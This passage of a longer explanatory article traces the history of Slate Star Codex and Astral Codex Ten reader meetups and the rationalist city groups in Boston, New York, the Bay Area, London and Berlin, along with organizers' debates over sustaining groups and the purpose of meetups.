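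Alexander also wanted to know whether the new people would stay, and had suggested that organizers pass around a sign-up sheet for future meetups. At the 40 meetups with usable data, the number of new names averaged 77 percent of the group's previous regular attendance, with averages of 170 percent on the tour and 58 percent elsewhere. He found the overall figure implausibly large if it meant that one event had nearly doubled the size of SSC groups around the world.

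Many of the people who signed up may not have come back, because writing down an email address takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. If they had returned at 17 percent, the better of the two rates that mingyuan found in 2017, a group that usually had 100 people would have gained about 13, not 77. The data were also incomplete. Some organizers said they had no sign-up sheet and had just asked for people's emails, without saying how many they got. Across all the meetups, organizers reported 339 new names, less than a quarter of the number who attended.

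Alexander was more confident about a sentence he had put in the listings, which invited people to come even if they felt awkward, were not typical readers or worried that nobody would like them. Many people told him they had come only because of it. This suggests that some of the newcomers the 2017 organizer feared losing were staying away from the start, before rationalists could dominate them. Stockholm's 2026 entry used almost the same words.

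Buck Shlegeris and a few other effective altruists from the Bay Area also went on the tour, to talk to people about effective altruism and possibly steer them toward jobs at its organizations. Alexander was open about this and thought closer ties with effective altruism could also help the meetups. When he asked for someone to start a meetup in a city without one, a woman usually volunteered, and the ratio of women to men among organizers was almost twice that among his readers. He guessed that the groups lacked social initiative and thought that effective altruism, which had more women, might supply some. One commenter said that people who would enjoy organizing often think it presumptuous to appoint themselves, so somebody should just ask them.

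### The pandemic and a new coordinator

Alexander meant to survey the organizers again a year later to learn how many of the new people had stayed, but by then there was a pandemic. When he resumed the rounds on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, the first entry in the 2021 list was the blog's online meetup. Not all the surviving groups grew much. One in Northampton, Massachusetts, started with the 2018 round and had a dip during the pandemic. In August 2026 it was still meeting on Saturdays, usually with four to six people.

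Skyler Crossman replaced mingyuan as coordinator, a job Alexander now called "Meetups Czar", in January 2023. The announcement introduced him as a member of the Boston group, according to *Skyler*, a page in an index of the blog's archive. In spring 2026, Crossman wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that, besides compiling the lists, he reimburses groups that need money, keeps advice for new organizers and handles complaints that local organizers cannot settle.

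In 2017, readers disagreed about whether anyone should supervise the meetups. The Philadelphia host planned to break the ice by asking people why most of them were white men. The question did not seem like a good idea to mingyuan, who wrote as an Asian woman whose own meetup had only ever drawn white men. One reader wanted Alexander to issue guidelines, and another did not want him policing what organizers said. Alexander does not seem to have stepped in.

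Crossman has gone further in at least one case, the 2026 entry for Washington. He warned readers that a man who might claim to be hosting the event had no authority to do so, and asked the man to stop using the names of Alexander's blogs. As coordinator, Crossman cannot stop anyone from holding a meetup, but he can leave it off the list and tell readers why.

### Cities listed, meetups held and people attending

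The number of cities listed has stayed high since the pandemic. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* listed meetups in 205 cities. The number fell to 183 in *Meetups Everywhere 2023* and 171 in *Meetups Everywhere 2024*, then rose to more than 180 in *Meetups Everywhere 2025*. The spring 2026 total was about the same. These figures count places where someone had volunteered before the meetups took place, so they are not comparable with the 81 confirmed in 2019.

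Alexander mentioned Baghdad in his introductions in 2022, 2023 and 2024 as an example of how far the meetups reached. But the organizer there wrote in 2026 that he had tried to host a few times and no one had come, so this time he would go only if somebody contacted him first.

A commenter that spring similarly said that Oklahoma had not really had a meetup of two or more people since 2021. Crossman agreed and thought Baghdad and Cape Coral, Florida, were in a similar position. These three cases do not show that attendance fell everywhere after 2021. In Leipzig, three of the 23 members of the group's chat met on time and practiced walking on stilts, but no newcomers came.

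The lists also leave out some active groups. San Francisco was missing at first in spring 2026, and Crossman thought its monthly meetups had stopped. He added the group after a regular objected that it had not missed a month in years. It had moved off the mailing list he was watching. The group in North Carolina's Research Triangle had been left out the previous autumn, which its organizer attributed to a clerical error in *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025).

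Alexander says he publicizes meetups twice a year because many people are vaguely interested but will not try one until he makes a big deal of it. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that some of them then start going regularly, but did not say how many. Crossman counted 31 US states with a meetup in the spring 2026 round, and thought that a little over 20 had groups that met more often than twice a year. He warned that he sometimes misses a group because its members plan everything in a WhatsApp chat he is not in.

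## What the older city groups became, and the argument over their purpose

### Boston

*May Meetups!* (Crossman, 2026) listed twelve events for Boston readers on nine different days in May 2026. Seven were board game evenings, and the others included a walk in an arboretum, a discussion of a short story and an online gathering for people about to travel to LessOnline, a rationalist conference in California. Crossman planned to run five of the events himself, and other members had taken on the rest.

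Boston's LessWrong meetups are older than the mailing list he sent to readers of Scott Alexander's blogs. By October 2012 LessWrong readers were meeting twice a month in a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A year later they were meeting every Sunday at Citadel, a new group house (a home shared by members of the community) in Somerville. *Meetup : Cambridge, MA Meetup* (2013) lists the fixed order of each afternoon: conversation, a presentation that began promptly at 2:30, discussion in smaller groups, then dinner. Citadel closed in late 2016 or 2017. Under *What's the rationalist scene there like?*, one local remembered the scene as much more active before then, although another house in Cambridge later hosted LessWrong meetups.

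By October 2018, Slate Star Codex readers had their own monthly meetup at MIT, which Beal (2018) announced in *Boston SSC Meetup*. At one time they shared a monthly event with Cambridge Less Wrong, the *Cambridge LW SSC Meetup*. Dan Elton announced in August 2021 that in-person meetups were starting again. He was working with Taymon Beal and with Robi Rahman, the Washington organizer in 2017, and he called Cambridge Less Wrong a "related" group.

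The two still looked separate three years later. In *Feedback and. . . oops, it's time to overthrow the organizers*, Crossman (2024) listed twelve pages, mailing lists, chats and calendars for Boston meetups, of which five were for Astral Codex Ten readers and seven for LessWrong readers. Cambridge LessWrong's page on LessWrong showed events until September 2025. In *March Meetups*, Crossman (2026) wrote that the groups had "kind of merged a bit". The skills sessions he advertised to Alexander's readers that March were at the same address as Cambridge LessWrong's last listed event. The present group therefore seems to combine both, with the newer mailing list as its main channel.

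### New York and its winter weekend

In March 2018, New York's group met every Tuesday in lower Manhattan for a talk, discussion or exercise. Subjects ranged from decision theory to the replication crisis in psychology, and members once built a wire dragon, according to the LessWrong Wiki.

New York is better known among rationalists for its Secular Solstice each winter. Rationalists there held the first in 2011. In 2013 they moved it from a living room to a theater, with professional musicians, and people began traveling long distances to attend.

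Those travelers wanted somewhere to sleep and to keep talking, and the Rationalist Megameetup came to provide both. Crossman, who writes on LessWrong as Screwtape, told its history in *On the Rationalist Megameetup* (2024). The event began some months before the first Solstice, as an invitation to groups in nearby cities to share cars to New York and sleep on members' couches. In 2014 the organizers moved it to Solstice weekend, mainly at a group house called Highgarden. By 2016 they had lost the use of the house, and that year they met in a mall, which people found much less satisfying. The next year an organizer named Taymon, probably Taymon Beal, rented an apartment for the weekend. Someone else took over in 2018, and Crossman did in 2019. After a break for the pandemic he ran it again in 2022, and attendees complained so much about crowding that he moved it to a hotel.

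In 2024 the Megameetup and Solstice shared a Brooklyn hotel (*2024 NYC Secular Solstice and Megameetup*, 2024). Skyler (2024) wrote in *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* that the organizers had filled every space they had used since 2019.

Crossman thinks the event has to be in New York, on Solstice weekend, with beds, room for most of the Solstice audience afterwards, and a price students can afford. He doubts any venue can meet all these conditions, and expects the low price to be the first one dropped. He would regret that because of his own experience. At his first Solstice he stayed in a distant hostel, lived on canned fruit and granola bars, and made no friends. The next time he slept at the Megameetup, which cost less than the hostel, and he made many friends there.

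### Berkeley, San Francisco and the South Bay

In *PSA* (2023), maia, who had lived in San Francisco, warned that most of the Bay Area community was in Berkeley and Oakland, although people outside California often speak of the whole area as one community. A 45-minute train ride was enough to keep people from socializing casually. San Francisco lost members to Berkeley just as distant cities did, perhaps faster because the move was easier. Some people accepted terrible commutes to live near their friends.

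Commenters with more recent experience mostly agreed. One had lived in all three cities and found that even downtown Oakland was too far from friends' houses to walk. Another thought San Francisco had enough rationalists and effective altruists to be its own community, partly because the big AI companies were there. The same commenter said the South Bay had lost nearly everyone except the economist David Friedman.

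Newcomers had trouble finding any of it. Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape (2024), in *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025*, wrote that the community had "an entry problem" because many listed groups were dead and conversation had moved to private chats. The previous index had disappeared, apparently because its owner forgot to renew the web address. Their replacement, last revised in January 2025, listed Thursday dinners near the Berkeley campus, a San Francisco meetup on the first Saturday of each month, irregular gatherings at Friedman's home in San Jose, and a choir open to anyone who could match a pitch.

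The Thursday dinners already existed in spring 2023, when Berkeley's Astral Codex Ten readers met at the Rose Garden Inn, "a rationalist event space" (*Berkeley, California, USA ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2023* (2023)). Lighthaven, the venue at that address, now has a regular reading group for Yudkowsky's Sequences. For the 68th session, in February 2026, Garrett (2026) asked people to do about 20 minutes of reading beforehand (*Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #68 (Tuesday 2/3)*). The organizers then put them into random groups to discuss it.

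### London

London's meetups recovered from their uncertain first year. One newcomer estimated that about a dozen people came in March 2011 (*London meetup, Sunday 2011-03-06 14:00, near Holborn reminder*, 2011). By July the organizers were holding small meetups every two weeks and a larger one every two months at the Shakespeare's Head pub near Holborn, with a picture of a paperclip on the table so people could find them (*Meetup : Two-monthly London Meetup*). In October 2014 the group still met there every other Sunday, usually with 5 to 15 people, according to sixes_and_sevens (2014) in *Meetup : London Social*. The next spring, the same organizer wrote in *What have we learned from meetups?* that London had held regular, well-attended meetups for a few years and "irregular, badly-attended ones for even longer than that".

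At the end of 2015 the London group tried a new name for its usual meeting. Hazelden (2015), in *Diaspora meetup*, proposed advertising it to Slate Star Codex readers as a gathering of the LessWrong "diaspora", to describe the group more accurately. He wanted readers to know that they did not have to agree with either blog or think themselves clever enough. One member misread the email and arrived at the pub a week early, and others joined him. The London group was therefore inviting Alexander's readers more than a year before he asked anyone to organize a meetup.

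In October 2021, his readers met on a terrace at the Barbican arts center (*Open Thread 194 + London/Oxford Meetups This Weekend*). The change of venue makes it hard to tell whether the old fortnightly group organized the event.

### What kept groups going

In 2018 mingyuan, who had run the Chicago group, interviewed members and organizers of eight rationality groups and collected anecdotes from dozens more. She found that almost every successful group had at least two people acting as organizers. One committed person could start a group, but it might not survive if that person fell ill or took a new job. One group in New Hampshire had unanimously elected a dictator, while the much larger Seattle group gave members formal roles such as moderator and welcomer.

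Groups that lasted had usually replaced at least one founder, as New York did when Will Ryan took over from Jasen Murray. Crossman tried to prepare Boston for this in August 2024 by inviting members to a session where only people who had not run a meetup in the past year could plan the next one. Existing organizers could answer questions but not help. He wrote that groups most often die when their main organizers get busy and nobody else has the knowledge or confidence to take over.

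jenn, an organizer who had run about a hundred meetups and two weekend retreats in two years, thought burnout was the failure to avoid above all. In December 2025 jenn advised organizers to drop any task they hated, even if the meetup got worse, because a mediocre group that continues is better than an excellent one that stops. jenn had given up arranging lodging for weekend gatherings. Crossman considers beds essential to the Megameetup, but he had also handed over part of the work: in 2024 attendees found their own roommates in a chat group, where the year before he had sorted them into rooms himself.

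After his 2019 tour, Alexander wrote that cities with rationalist group houses had far more community than cities without them, even where both had good meetups. People in one city were still mourning the loss of their main house. Boston's memories of Citadel and the Megameetup's year in a mall support him, but close friends are also more likely to rent a house together, so the houses explain only part of the difference. Group houses are also fragile. A commenter on his report pointed out that people who can afford to live alone often prefer to, while those who can't may struggle to finance a large house. High rents may help by making well-off people willing to share.

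The Moscow and Berlin groups lasted in other ways. In August 2018, Slava Matyukhin published a three-year retrospective on Moscow's community hub, later known to LessWrong readers as Kocherga. German rationalists formed a registered association, LessWrong Germany, which had a five-figure annual budget by 2019. Berlin had several groups for rationality exercises, reading and socializing, each run by different people, so losing one organizer could not end them all. The city also hosts a three-day European Community Weekend every year (*LessWrong Rationality WaitButWhy SlateStarCodex Berlin*). Crossman dates the first to 2014. He thinks only the Berlin and New York weekends became established annual events, out of the regional gatherings that started in those years, including ones in Australia and Canada. He attended Berlin's in 2023 and took notes on how to improve his own.

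### What departures cost

mingyuan joined a version of the Chicago group in March 2015. It lasted three months, and then all four other members moved to the Bay Area to work for effective altruist organizations. She thought this was almost certainly the right decision for each of them, partly because Chicago had no community to keep them. That is also why it was hard to build one. Her advice to a later organizer was to rely on people committed to staying, and not to let a group depend on students. By then she had left too.

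New York could absorb such losses better. Raymond Arnold, who had helped run its meetups, had left for California by November 2017. Members described the loss as sad, but the group carried on. In their 2018 review of Boston's effective altruism group, Baron and Beal listed distance from the Bay Area among its problems, along with student turnover and volunteers' other commitments.

People have argued since about 2016 over whether moving to the Bay Area is good for the individual or for the community, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*. The page cites a 2017 report from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, which found that moving there because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. The move may not have caused the increase, since ambitious people may be more likely both to move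 and to find influential work. The finding also doesn't cover what happened to the groups these participants left.

Berkeley offers things a small group cannot, such as a choir and a large pool of possible partners and friends. But a member in Portland, Oregon, replied to maia that about 20 regulars were enough for a few close relationships and a good range of opinions, and that 200 would add little. An organizer living near Boston wrote in *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* that someone in a city with no rationalists might well gain by moving, but should first ask where the people they actually talk to live.

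### What meetups are for

Organizers who wanted meetups to do more than provide company had trouble telling whether they succeeded. In *Why don't you attend your local LessWrong meetup?*, philh (2014) asked for feedback on groups in any city, since newcomers often came for a week or two and vanished without explanation. Sydney's organizers wanted to improve members' lives. They surveyed members once, after six months, but one organizer wrote in 2015, in reply to the London organizer's questions, that they had learned nothing useful. They could measure only whether people had been social. They did ask members to commit to a concrete task each month, such as reading a book or losing a kilogram, and checked the results at the next session.

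A vague purpose also makes a meetup harder to plan. In *Building a Community Institution In Five Hours A Week* (2017), spiralingintocontrol, who had run groups with a partner in two cities, argued that "have a meetup" is not a real goal, but that giving newcomers a relaxed place to meet established members is, because an organizer can tell what it requires.

mingyuan took the question further in February 2018. She had started her own group with no aim except to start one. Her interviews suggested that meetups turned some people into committed rationalists or effective altruists, kept others motivated, and sent people to CFAR workshops who would not otherwise have gone. She did not know how often any of this happened. She accepted that groups exist mainly to serve their members, but friendship was not her only reason for working on them. She hoped they could make human extinction slightly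 less likely, and so she counted moving to a major hub as a benefit, even though it could leave a group like Chicago's with nobody to run it.

In September 2019 she made a more definite proposal, offering $100 for each written account of a meetup, up to one a week per group, and suggesting a shared monthly topic. She had been reading about early twentieth-century physicists, who attended one another's lectures and exchanged letters, and about Benjamin Franklin's discussion club, the Junto. Meetups had similar conversations but published nothing, so the Berkeley group never heard what the Chicago group had worked out, and dozens of groups had probably discussed the same essay without building on one another's ideas. Members outside the hubs also felt that real progress came from a few famous people in California. The payments ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

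One former organizer agreed with her diagnosis and said he had quit because his meetups achieved so little, though most people seemed content with them as social groups. Others defended repetition because membership changes, and a group that read the Sequences together in 2014 cannot assume that its later members know them. Another commenter feared a "monoculture" in which no group would be trying anything that could reveal a mistake in the shared strategy. He preferred the written accounts, but warned that people speak differently when they know someone is taking notes for publication. A Berlin member objected that a central topic would take initiative away from local groups, and said that his own did exercises rather than topical discussions. mingyuan replied that she did not mean to force anything on groups like Berlin's, and wanted to help the many smaller ones whose members had complained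 in her survey that they only ever socialized.

Her reply answers the objection about compulsion, though a popular default can still crowd out local ideas. The objection about notes is harder to answer, because the friendships that keep a group going depend on conversations that nobody expects to see posted online.

Arnold joined the argument four days later with *Meetups* (2019). In his experience, perhaps 3 people in a group of 20 wanted to do something demanding, and most of the value of an evening came from the chat after the talk. But he had seen attendance fall in New York whenever meetings became mostly social. He thought relaxing together was more rewarding after the group had done something demanding. His evidence is his own memory of organizing in a city with many other ways to spend an evening, and a purely social group might do better in a town with fewer. The Austin group had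 met weekly for about four years by 2015, mostly to talk, eat or play games, with between 3 and 9 people.

Arnold also doubted that meetups could be the main place for serious work. The most driven members tend to outgrow them and start organizations, which have to hire people instead of welcoming everyone.

jenn's advice of December 2025 put the climb before the meeting. Organizers should assign readings often and stop making allowances for regulars who skip them without a good excuse, though a newcomer could be forgiven the first time. If enough people in a small group arrive unprepared, the discussion has to accommodate them, which punishes those who did the work and gives them less reason to do it again. jenn opened meetings by asking everyone who had done the reading to raise a hand, and enjoyed the surprise on newcomers' faces when all the hands went up.

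Earlier organizers had reached the opposite conclusion. One from Boston told a counterpart in Vancouver that relying on people to prepare does not work, and recommended a short, well-rehearsed talk instead. Another found that Sequences discussions often drew half as many people as the group's other meetups. A commenter on jenn's post used to set aside the first hour for reading, but had been pleasantly surprised by how well assigned readings worked at Lighthaven. Being strict about the reading is riskier for a group of five than for one in Berkeley, which has plenty of people to choose from, or in a college town like the one where jenn lived.

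Crossman replied on LessWrong two days after jenn's post with *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*. jenn had teased him that a meetups czar has to give responsible advice. He had written in 2024 that he would feel he was failing if people at the Megameetup made friends for ten years but learned nothing about reasoning or making decisions. In Boston he emphasizes practice more than reading. At his March 2026 sessions, members drilled several skills, as a soccer team would, and argued in small groups while a spotter watched for bad habits.

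He planned an experiment for 23 May that was closer to what mingyuan had wanted. He would accept about half the people who applied, suggest a long list of readings on AI, and have the group write down its best account of how AI could go well, possibly for publication. Another member was hosting board games four hours after the experiment was due to start.
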